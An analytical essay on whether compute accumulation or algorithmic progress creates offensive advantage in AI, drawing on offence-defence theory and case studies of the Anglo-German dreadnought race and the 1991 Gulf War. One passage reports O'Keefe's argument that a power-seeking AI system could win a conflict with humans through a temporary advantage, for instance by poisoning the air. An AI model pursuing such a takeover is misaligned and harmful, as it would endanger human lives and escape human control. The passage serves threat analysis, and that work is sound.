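# Compute accumulation and algorithmic progress as sources of offensive advantage in AI

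## What offensive advantage is, and how compute or algorithms could drive it

Offensive advantage exists when attacks succeed at a cost that defenders cannot match. Artificial intelligence (AI) could create it in several kinds of conflict, from break-ins on computer networks to battles between swarms of drones. An attacker could gain this advantage through accumulation, by buying more computer chips and gathering more data, or through technical advance, by using a new method or design that gets more out of the same chips. Which route matters more is important for regulation, because some laws impose duties or restrictions based on a fixed quantity of computing power (a compute threshold), and a better method can achieve the same capability while staying below that threshold.

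"Offensive advantage" can mean either that attacking is generally easier than defending, or that one actor has a lead over its rivals and can use it to attack. A country with ten times its neighbour's chips has a lead even if AI makes every border and network easier to defend.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on a large body of text split into word fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses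 a standard approximation in which training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Running the finished model takes further computation, called inference compute, which users often also count in tokens. Training compute mostly affects what the best available system can do, while inference compute affects how many copies someone can run and how long each can work on a problem. An attacker who downloads a finished model pays only for inference, not training.

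Data is the text, images or laboratory measurements that a model learns from. It is partly a separate resource from compute, but the two are linked because training on more data takes more arithmetic. In the scaling law that Ho and colleagues start from, a model's prediction error falls towards a floor as its parameter count and training text both grow, and a shortage of either limits the improvement.

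Algorithms are the methods developers use to design a network, train it, and choose and prepare its data. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so one algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. This measure works only for performance that somebody has already reached. Ho and colleagues also leave out improvements that come after the main training, such as prompting a model to reason in steps or combining it with a search procedure.

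A simple identity ties the pieces together:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked through an early case. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years they put the gain in efficiency at about 25-fold, so effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold. Put differently, an experimenter stuck with the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of that year's largest run to match the largest run of 2018. (Hernandez and Brown thought it unclear how far their efficiency trend carried over to other AI tasks, so the figure is better as an illustration than as a measurement.)

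*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates hardware price-performance, the FLOP that a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, the performance achieved per FLOP. If a laboratory doubles its budget, buys chips with twice the FLOP per dollar and adopts a method that needs half the compute, its effective compute increases eightfold. A count of physical computing power would include only the fourfold increase from the larger budget and better chips. Developers can also adopt new algorithms faster than new chips. They can use a better training method in their next run, and a more efficient way of running models cuts costs immediately.

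Treating efficiency as one number can mislead in questions about rivalry. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and found that the transformer, the design that now dominates language modelling, had a larger advantage over an older design when they used more compute. They write the gain as a function f(C), where the newer method needs compute C/f(C) to match the older method at compute C. A gain is scale-dependent if f rises with C. Most of the smaller improvements they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but scale-dependent improvements accounted for most of the total gain, so they infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. Their experiments stopped at models of about 29 million parameters, so their results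 for large models are extrapolated.

### The balance between attack and defence

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about the offence-defence balance, which informally means how easy it is to attack compared with defending against attacks. In an influential 1978 article, Robert Jervis described it both as how much an investment in attack achieves compared with an investment in defence, and as how much an actor gains by moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) argued for treating the first-mover advantage as a separate concept. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

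Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, accept that narrowing and make it more general. They begin with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. "Success" can be an area of captured land, or the chance of disrupting a power grid. Their main measure, the ratio-for-success, is then

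R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success)

A larger value corresponds to an easier attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which a state has to invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a neighbour that has invested $1 million in defence. The ratio-for-success is 1/3. Lynn-Jones treated the balance as a fixed ratio, which implies that $6 million would beat a defence of $2 million. But suppose the defender's first million pays for a wall along half its border and the second million completes it. An attacker who could previously walk round the end now has to break through, which might cost $12 million. The ratio-for-success would then fall to 1/6, even though the technology is unchanged. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe make the balance a function of what the defender spends. They also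 use a second measure, success-from-a-ratio, which is the success an attacker can expect when the two sides' budgets are in a fixed proportion, such as equal.

On these definitions, the balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors, so no single balance describes an era or a technology. A state might spend little to black out a neighbour's electricity for a day but a ruinous amount to occupy its capital. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) similarly argues that one AI system can favour attackers in one domain and defenders in another. Its examples include AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which can help chemists find treatments and could also help someone design a harmful biological agent.

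Corsi and colleagues suspect that attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. This is plausible for threats like fabricated video, where the tools are accessible and the damage is hard to counter. It is less convincing as a general rule because it leaves out how much each side spends, which decided the outcome in the wall example.

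### Does the balance move at all?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, even through technological revolutions. He points to estimates of war death rates from 1400 to 2013, which swing widely from year to year but have almost no long-run trend, although soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Similarly, he argues, computation has become about seven orders of magnitude cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold the territory it takes, and hackers have to secure their own machines, so a technology that makes attack easier also exposes the people who use it.

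In his reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees that the lack of a trend is interesting but denies that deaths measure the balance. The theory predicts more wars when attack is easy, but also longer wars when defence is easy, and these can kill just as many people. The First World War, for example, was defence-dominant and extremely deadly. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, which shows a clear long-run trend. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups could have held 100,000 years ago.

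O'Keefe's next two arguments concern a future conflict between humans and an AI system that seeks power. A temporary advantage may be enough for such a system, because the conqueror's later difficulties don't help a society that has already been conquered. The system may also have no need to defend against its own weapons. If it poisoned the air, humans would have to spend enormous sums to survive, while the system might lose little. O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600. One reader offered a different explanation, that early wars may have been as destructive for the countries that fought them, but later wars involved more of the planet at once.

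The objection about measurement seems right, and it removes most of the support that the war data gave Tabarrok. His computing example is open to a related doubt, because companies put valuable business online only as far as they can protect it. Damage could therefore stay steady even if the balance shifted a lot toward attackers or defenders. The argument that attackers must also defend holds up better, at least between similar states that can copy each other's weapons. It applies less to a small group with little of its own to protect.

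### Three ways technology can shift a balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways technology can change an offense-defense balance. First, it can create a new form of conflict with its own balance, as computer networks did. Second, it can change how investments turn into success within an existing form of conflict. Armies of the same size would fare differently with the weapons of 1850 than with those of 1914, because machine guns and barbed wire had made attack much harder by then. Third, it can raise the amount that both sides invest, by making them richer or their equipment cheaper and more powerful. In this third case, the contest success function stays the same and the two sides move to a different point on it.

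A change in how investments turn into success closely resembles technical advance, and a rise in investment resembles accumulation. A shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019), connects this to Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative arms races, in which states compete over new forms of force, and quantitative ones, in which they compete over larger numbers of an existing form. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effects of quantitative change are easier to foresee, because a new form of force usually calls for new tactics, which armies work out by trial and error.

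Accumulation can shift the balance between offense and defense even when both sides accumulate equally, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion shows. In their illustrative version, a front has ten points where an attacker might break through, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force at a point. To break through, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at that point. Because the defender does not know where the attack will come, it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its force at as few points as it can. The force that gets through at each point is the attacking force there minus twice the defending force there.

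With two units on each side, the attacker fills two points and meets 0.2 units of defence at each. It loses 0.4 units at each point, so 1.2 units get through in total. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last two columns hold the defender's force fixed and set the level of success at one unit getting through.

| Force on each side | Attacking force that gets through | Attacking force needed to get one unit through | Ratio-for-success |
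|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | no force is enough | 0 |

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, when both sides have small forces, increasing them mainly helps the attacker, who can exploit thin stretches of the defender's line. As forces grow further, the defender can fill those gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in a model of attackers and defenders competing to discover software flaws. The invasion model is highly idealised (no reinforcements arrive and every point on the front is alike), but they report that the mechanism survives reasonable changes to the assumptions. As a historical parallel, they cite the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications that France did not extend along the Belgian frontier, partly because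 of cost. Germany attacked around it in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, the defence would plausibly have done better.

Increasing both sides' resources can eventually defeat attackers in some conflicts but help them indefinitely in others. In a model of ships firing interceptors at incoming missiles, some interceptors miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in each other's way. Doubling both arsenals therefore doubles the number of missiles that hit.

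Better algorithms can count as either a rise in investment or a change in how investment turns into success. Suppose a new method halves the compute that an AI tool needs to search a program for flaws, and both sides adopt it. If the unit of investment is searching capability, both sides have doubled their investment, and the relationship between investment and success is unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat more efficient search tools this way. If the unit is dollars, neither side has invested more, but each dollar achieves more. So part of the dispute over whether compute or algorithms drive offensive advantage depends on the choice of unit.

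Some algorithmic progress has effects that buying more chips would not. New tools might find different flaws from the ones human experts find. If highly optimised tools tend to find the same flaws as each other, the defender will have repaired more of the flaws the attacker finds, which favours defence even if neither side searches more. Conversely, compute accumulation could open up a new form of conflict if the attack requires an ability that only a very large model has.

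### Growth, lead and advantage in attack

An argument that "compute is what matters", or that algorithms are, can be an answer to any of three questions:

- What makes AI capabilities grow?
- What puts one actor ahead of another?
- What favours attack over defence when both sides have the same tools?

The source of growth in effective compute can differ from the source of a state's lead. Suppose a large state has 100 units of compute and a small state has 10. Researchers publish a method that doubles efficiency, and both states adopt it without buying more chips. Their effective compute rises to 200 and 20. The new method accounts for all of this growth, but the large state's lead is still ten to one and comes entirely from having more chips.

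Suppose instead that the method's gain depends on scale, multiplying effective compute by four for the large state and by two for the small state. Effective compute becomes 400 and 20, so the large state's lead doubles to twenty to one even though both states have the method. If the small state instead discovers the original doubling and keeps it secret, effective compute is 100 and 20, and the lead shrinks to five to one.

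To tell whether attack gets easier, we need to see what happens when both sides have equal resources and grow together, as in the invasion model. When each side's force doubles from one unit to two, the force that gets through rises from 0.8 to 1.2, which helps the attacker. When each side doubles again to four, the force that gets through falls back to 0.8, which helps the defender. The results are the same whether the doubling comes from more tanks or better ones, as long as the only improvement is that each tank does the work of two.

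*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient algorithms. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every actor reach a higher level than before. In the paper's illustration, the largest investor is the first to attain some capability. Further efficiency gains later bring that capability within reach of an actor with a moderate budget, but by then the largest investor has reached a much higher level and so keeps its lead.

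If that capability is dangerous, the largest investor's lead protects people only where its more advanced systems can block an attack that uses the older capability, which depends on the offence-defence balance in that conflict. The spread also creates a problem for any rule that relies on monitoring chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that, as hardware and algorithms improve, inspectors must either monitor a growing amount of compute or start with a very large amount to detect someone training a model to a given level of capability.

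## HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race, 1906-1914

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much stronger than earlier ones that many people thought it made them all obsolete. Britain had the most of these older ships. Germany, which had been building a fleet against Britain since 1898, soon copied the new type. The race that followed shows how far a technical advance can cancel a lead built up over decades.

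### What was new in the ship

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns and an assortment of smaller ones, and gunners found it hard to control the fire of so many calibres. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns and no medium-sized ones. It could fire eight heavy guns to one side, compared with four on earlier ships. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines instead of piston engines. Older battleships made 15 to 18 knots and risked breakdowns if they ran at full speed for long. Dreadnought could sustain almost 21 knots, which would let it choose whether to fight them.

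Little of this was secret. Ross points out in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that an Italian designer, Vittorio Cuniberti, and an American naval officer both published proposals in 1903 for battleships with uniform heavy guns. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, British naval leaders also knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning such ships. Britain gained time by building quickly. The Portsmouth dockyard began Dreadnought in October 1905 and finished it in fourteen months, partly by using guns and turrets made for other ships. American yards began their first two battleships of the type in December 1906 and did not complete them until early 1910.

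Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, also ordered three battlecruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour and higher speed. Published counts of dreadnoughts differ in large part because only some include battlecruisers.

### The race year by year

1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) reports that Grand Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval programme, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, enough to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. According to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), Tirpitz reasoned that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of winning, and he believed Britain could neither pay for 90 nor find crews for them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, he was assuming a ratio-for-success of 60/90, or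 two-thirds, with Britain as the attacker.

Germany's naval law of 1906 provided for three large ships of the new types a year, and the law of 1908 raised that to four a year for the next four years. History Learning Site lists the battleships each country added, apparently by launch date and excluding battlecruisers. The running totals and percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| Year | British launches | German launches | British total | German total | German total as % of British |
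|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 67 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 88 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 73 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 69 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 | 68 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 | 16 | 62 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 17 | 59 |

Germany launched its first four dreadnoughts in 1908, two years after Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, and by the end of 1909 it had seven to Britain's eight. Germany nearly caught up partly by copying and partly because Britain launched just four battleships in all of 1908 and 1909, under a Liberal government that wanted to spend less on the navy and pay for old-age pensions.

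Britain's lead was also larger than eight to seven suggests. Britain had launched three battlecruisers in 1907, before Germany had any, and a newly launched ship still needed a year or more of work. HMS Neptune, for example, was launched in September 1909 and entered service in January 1911.

Even so, the figures caused a panic. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that Germany would have thirteen dreadnoughts in 1911, not the expected nine, while Britain would have sixteen. *The British Navy*, a newspaper report of his speech, adds that he thought four more German ships possible by April 1912. The opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, thought Germany might have twenty-one in 1912, according to The Spectator (1909). These estimates were much too high. Germany had only seventeen, including battlecruisers, when war broke out in August 1914.

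Counts for August 1914 vary, but they all show a clear British lead. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* gives 20 completed British dreadnoughts to 13 German. The article on *Dreadnought* in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online includes battlecruisers and gives 29 to 17. (The table's totals are the same only by coincidence, since it leaves out battlecruisers and includes unfinished ships.) The encyclopedia's article on the race also includes ships under construction and gives 45 to 26. Germany was below Tirpitz's two-thirds ratio on every count, though only just on the first. History of War adds that damage to British ships and the completion of a new German class closed the gap in early 1915, before Britain reopened it.

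### Ships in service and the capacity to build more

A new warship design can make a navy's existing ships less valuable while leaving most of its shipbuilding capacity intact, because yards that built the old ships can usually build the new ones. If the older ships count for nothing, the ratio between two fleets soon depends on how fast each side builds.

Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, writes that British-built or British-owned ships carried some 80–90% of ocean trade by the late nineteenth century. Britain's enormous shipbuilding industry could produce complex warships more cheaply and much faster than any other country's. The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, therefore made a policy of building cautious designs in batches and letting other countries experiment, expecting to copy any useful innovation and field its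 own version before the inventor did.

In 1909 ministers feared they had lost this advantage. The Spectator reported McKenna's warning that British yards would struggle to keep level with Germany's. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, said it was no longer true that Germany needed thirty months to build a ship and Britain twenty-four. Much of the worry concerned the factories that supplied the yards. Arthur Lee, a member of parliament, claimed that the German arms firm Krupp could make more armour, guns and gun mountings than all the great British firms combined.

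The Admiralty had known about the expansion at Krupp and in the German shipyards since the winter of 1907-8, but McKenna told the House of Commons that it had no indication that Germany would start ships ahead of schedule (Hansard, 1909). The British knew about Germany's capacity but not how quickly Germany would use it.

The government responded by seeking to order armour, guns and mountings in advance, to be certain of having twenty dreadnoughts. British capacity also had limits, and in August 1909 a speaker in the Commons warned that postponing ships could congest the yards in 1910-11, according to Hansard. British yards launched five battleships in 1911 and seven in 1913, while German yards launched three in each of those years.

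Britain also had greater resources than Germany from the start of the race. McKenna presented navy estimates of £40.6 million for 1910-11 (Hansard, 1910), and the government raised new taxes through the "People's Budget" to help pay for them, even though this caused a constitutional crisis. Germany struggled to raise revenue because of domestic political obstacles, and a growing number of critics wanted the army to come first. Still, German launches stayed above two-thirds of the British total from 1909 to 1912 if battlecruisers are left out, so 1914-1918-online's article on the race slightly overstates Britain's advantage when it concludes that Britain had won almost as soon as the race began.

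Tirpitz had wanted to compete only on the number of ships. According to Seligmann, Britain responded by building more ships and also kept making them bigger, faster and better armed, which raised the cost of each one. By 1914 Dreadnought itself was out of date. Each improvement made earlier dreadnoughts on both sides less valuable and the next ship more expensive, so technical advance reinforced the advantage of the country with more money.

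Some historians, usually called revisionists, argue that France and Russia worried the Admiralty more than Germany did. 1914-1918-online accepts that this was so until well after 1906, but finds that Germany had become a primary concern by 1908. Seligmann rejects the revisionist view more firmly, pointing out that Japan had destroyed Russia's fleet in 1904-5 and that Britain stationed its new battleships facing Germany. The dispute concerns Britain's motives more than the result of the race, which was that Britain outbuilt Germany.

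### Did the new design reset the contest?

*Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* argues that HMS Dreadnought reset the naval race by making all previous battleship designs obsolete, which eliminated Britain's existing advantage. Tirpitz at first saw a golden opportunity, because both navies were starting from nothing in the new type.

Contemporaries disagreed about whether only dreadnoughts counted. In July 1908 McKenna and a colleague argued that any estimate of naval strength had to include the powerful older fleet, and The Spectator (1908) said that leaving it out would be fatal. By March 1909, many in the debate assumed that dreadnought numbers alone would decide who controlled the sea. Navy General Board, a naval history site, traces the sharp distinction between old and new ships to Fisher's publicity for Dreadnought. In a policy summary of January 1907, Fisher himself treated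 cost-effectiveness as the ship's main advantage.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the value of the older ships. Suppose that Britain had 40 older battleships and Germany 20 (invented figures), and that each was worth a fraction *w* of a dreadnought. Britain's advantage at the end of 1909, using the launches in the table, is then

(8 + 40*w*) ÷ (7 + 20*w*)

If *w* is zero, the advantage has fallen from 2 to 1 before Dreadnought to 1.14 to 1. If four older ships were worth one dreadnought, it has fallen only to 1.5 to 1. For 1914 the same two assumptions give 1.71 and 1.77, so by then the value of the older ships hardly affects the answer. (The right value of *w* depends on how numbers trade against quality in battle, which is the subject of Lanchester's laws.)

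In *Dreadnought: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?* (2007), the historian John Brooks observes that Fisher abandoned Britain's habit of reacting to other countries' innovations. In Ross's summary of the argument, Britain could have developed the older type of battleship one step further without risking its security, and would have delayed a race it did not want. Ross replies that the battlecruisers already on order would have exposed the low speed and limited heavy armament of any improved older ship.

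Brooks's argument about timing is reasonable. Brooks does not deny that dreadnoughts may have been inevitable, and Britain's yards gave it good reason to expect that it could catch up quickly. The argument for preserving the old fleet's value is weaker, because American or Japanese dreadnoughts would have reduced that value anyway.

The evidence supports a reset that was partial and temporary. Germany could copy the design in about two years, and Britain's older ships counted for less against it, so the gap narrowed until about 1909. Britain's capacity to build and pay for new ships then restored its lead by 1914. (AI methods can also spread to rivals with fewer chips, though a developer can adopt a method much faster than a navy can build a ship.)

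### What a battle fleet shows about attack

These figures show which country was ahead, but they are weak evidence of whether attacking had become easier, because a battle fleet can both attack and defend. Britain relied on its battleships to prevent an invasion, but its planners also prepared for blockade and economic warfare. Tirpitz designed his fleet for a defensive war but meant to use it to coerce Britain into accepting Germany as an equal. Dreadnought's speed could serve either purpose, since a faster fleet can catch an enemy that retreats or escape from one that outnumbers it.

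The war did not settle the question. At Jutland in 1916, 37 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers fought 21 German ones. The battle was inconclusive, even though Britain's advantage was greater than the three to two that Tirpitz thought would make its victory certain. Morgan-Owen (2017), in *Jutland, History, and the First World War*, also recalls that the British fleet failed to stop German ships from shelling seaside towns early in the war and the navy struggled against German submarines in 1917.

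The torpedo illustrates the balance between attack and defence better than Dreadnought does. Fisher wrote in 1904 that fast torpedo craft and submarines could now attack any battleship, whereas previously only another battleship could sink one. Even a small navy could therefore threaten the most expensive ships, and an attacking fleet ran greater risks near an enemy's coast.

The revisionist Nicholas Lambert argues that Fisher planned to protect Britain from invasion mainly with these small craft. Seligmann's *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (2015) disputes this, because Fisher kept the newest battleships in a home fleet facing the North Sea and approved war plans that relied on them. Whatever Fisher intended, torpedoes threatened new battleships as well as old ones, and building more battleships did little to remove the threat.

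## The 1991 Gulf War: numbers, technology and skill

In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait and lost very few soldiers. Many analysts credited advanced weapons, while others pointed to larger forces or Iraqi incompetence. The war is an unusually good case for comparing these explanations because researchers later simulated one of its battles on a computer, changing the weapons and the troops' skill separately.

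### Lanchester's square law

Around the start of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a rule for how quality trades against numbers in battle. His square law gives a force's fighting strength as

strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Suppose that side A has A units, each destroying enemy units at rate a, and side B has B units, each doing so at rate b. Then

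dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The difference aA² − bB² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product at the start still has units left when the other has none.

Under this law, doubling the number of weapons is worth as much as quadrupling their quality. If 20 tanks fight 10 of equal quality, the strengths are 400 and 100, and the larger side wins with √(400 − 100), or about 17, tanks left. For the 10 to break even, each must be four times as good as an enemy tank. Likewise, 40 older battleships with a quarter of a dreadnought's quality would equal 20 dreadnoughts.

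The law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one, and stays equally effective throughout. It also assumes that nobody hides, retreats or receives reinforcements. If units instead fight one-to-one duels, or fire blindly into the area the enemy occupies, strength is quality times number (Lanchester's linear law), and a force outnumbered two to one needs only twice the quality to match its enemy.

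Real battles rarely meet these conditions. *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (Dupuy Institute, 2016) reports that nobody had found empirical support for Lanchester's theory, or for the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's force. Lanchester's equations do closely fit American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, but only with coefficients chosen to match that battle. The Dupuy Institute also lists three contradictory versions of the three-to-one rule, in which an attacker at that ratio loses three times as many soldiers as the defender, the same number, or a third as many.

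### Four explanations of the coalition's low losses

The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for about six weeks and began its ground invasion on 24 February. It lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a famously one-sided victory (Biddle 1996, *Victory Misunderstood*). Every published forecast had overestimated casualties by at least a factor of three, and most by more than a factor of ten.

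Air attacks alone do not seem to explain why the coalition lost so few armoured vehicles, because many Iraqi armoured units survived them and fought. Coalition air forces effectively grounded the Iraqi air force after the first week, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks, and could then attack ground targets almost unopposed. But Biddle estimates that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had lost less than 24% of its tanks. Conscripts near the border mostly surrendered, but divisions with at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back. In 1967 Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed 160, but the coalition lost about 40 armoured vehicles in all.

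Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, likewise concluded that air power was neither sufficient nor necessary for the victory, and gave more weight to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

The losses are hard to explain by superior ground weapons alone. The US Army's M1A1 tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, and guns effective at 3,000 metres. The US Marines mostly used 1960s-design tanks without these advantages, yet lost a smaller share of their tanks than the Army did. Biddle adds that Army units with M1A1s almost always lost their training battles in the Mojave Desert against a highly practised force simulating an enemy with T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks that Iraq's best units had.

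Numerical superiority is no better an explanation of the outcome, because the coalition outnumbered the Iraqis overall but not in several of the main battles. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size that was in prepared positions, and destroyed it in 40 minutes without losing a soldier.

That leaves Iraqi incompetence, which Biddle thinks was necessary but not enough. Earlier attackers with a large advantage in skill, including the Israelis in 1967, still had loss rates at least ten times the coalition's. This is the weakest step in the argument because, as Biddle concedes, skill gaps are hard to measure precisely, so his view that the gap in 1991 was no wider than earlier ones is a judgement.

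### How technology and skill can interact

Biddle argues that modern weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. The Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds could not stop a modern tank round, and on a flat desert they marked the tanks' positions for American gunners. This mistake was catastrophic against thermal sights and long-range guns, but against soldiers on foot with short-range guns it would have been harmful but perhaps not disastrous.

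Air power also had an indirect effect. Iraqi crews learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when they heard explosions, because tanks were targets and could do little against aircraft. Their scouts then failed to warn them of the ground attack, so many crews were in shelters when American tanks arrived. The Marines also attacked under the coalition's aircraft, which helps explain how they could win with old tanks and few losses.

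Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, reported that most theorists who stressed technology expected it to make soldiers' skill less important. Biddle's argument implies the opposite, at least for the weapons of 1991.

### Refighting the Battle of 73 Easting

The Battle of 73 Easting began in a sandstorm on 26 February. Three American cavalry troops, with 68 armoured vehicles between them, attacked a Republican Guard brigade. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire.

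The Institute for Defense Analyses, the Army and a Pentagon research agency reconstructed the battle minute by minute from surveys of the ground, documents and interviews. Analysts then varied the conditions in Janus, an Army combat simulation. The base case Biddle reports used the historical weapons and movements and included two Iraqi mistakes, which were preparing positions poorly and having no warning from scouts. The other runs changed the conditions as follows, where "air supremacy" means its indirect effect of keeping Iraqi crews away from their vehicles.

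| Run | US thermal sights | US air supremacy | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | US formation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | Yes | Poor | No | Concentrated | 2 |
| A | Yes | Yes | Good | Yes | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Good | No | Concentrated | 5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Poor | Yes | Concentrated | About 2 |
| D | No | Yes | Poor | Yes | Concentrated | 39 |
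| E | No | Yes | Poor | No | Concentrated | 16 |
| F | No | No | Poor | No | Concentrated | 40 |
| G | Yes | Yes | Poor | No | Strung out | More than 25 |

Correcting only the Iraqi positions raised American losses from 2 to 5, and only giving the Iraqis a warning made almost no difference. Doing both raised losses to almost 50, so either poor positions or a lack of warning was enough to ruin the defence. Alert crews in properly dug positions could keep their tanks below ground until they saw the Americans, so the American thermal sights had nothing to detect at long range and the fighting happened at much closer range.

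The value of the thermal sights also depended on what the Iraqis did. Removing the sights raised American losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes (base case to run E), but by about 37 when the Iraqis had a warning (C to D). If each factor added its own effect independently, these two differences would be equal. American skill mattered too. In run G the attackers had every technical advantage, but they arrived in small groups that could not destroy the defenders fast enough.

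Lanchester's law gives a rough measure of the change between the base case and run A. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. If those 86 vehicles were the entire Iraqi force, then the quality of an American vehicle relative to an Iraqi one was

- (86² − 0²) ÷ (68² − 66²) ≈ 28 in the base case
- (86² − 56²) ÷ (68² − 18²) ≈ 1 in run A.

The weapons were identical in both runs, so "quality" in Lanchester's formula depends on how both sides use their equipment. An analyst can't work it out from a tank's specifications.

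The base case, with two American losses, is close to the real battle, which had one. Run A requires more Iraqi improvement than it appears to, because Janus simulates American-quality crews on both sides unless analysts introduce specific mistakes. The Iraqis in run A therefore also had good gunnery and maintenance, and a real Iraqi brigade would have needed sweeping reforms to fight that well. The Army's own runs assumed less thorough digging, and their results were closer to those for a partly improved defence. The simulations therefore support the claim that a very skilled defender could have inflicted heavy losses, but modest improvements in Iraqi skill might have achieved little.

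### The critics' replies

Four analysts published replies in 1997. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, sets out their arguments and answers them.

Press argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi attack without loss, which he took to show that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks fired at close range but, on his account, could not penetrate the M1's armour, so technology was enough too. Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which usually brings far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, the Iraqis did destroy four M1s by hitting their thinner side and rear armour. Their main problem was aim, since at least 76 T-72s scored only 4 to 11 hits.

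The reply about Wadi al-Batin is convincing, because tanks that poor gunners can destroy are not invulnerable. But the two men were partly explaining different things, since Press wanted to explain why the victory was one-sided and Biddle why the winners' losses were exceptionally low. Either advantage might have been enough to win easily, but winning with so few losses required both.

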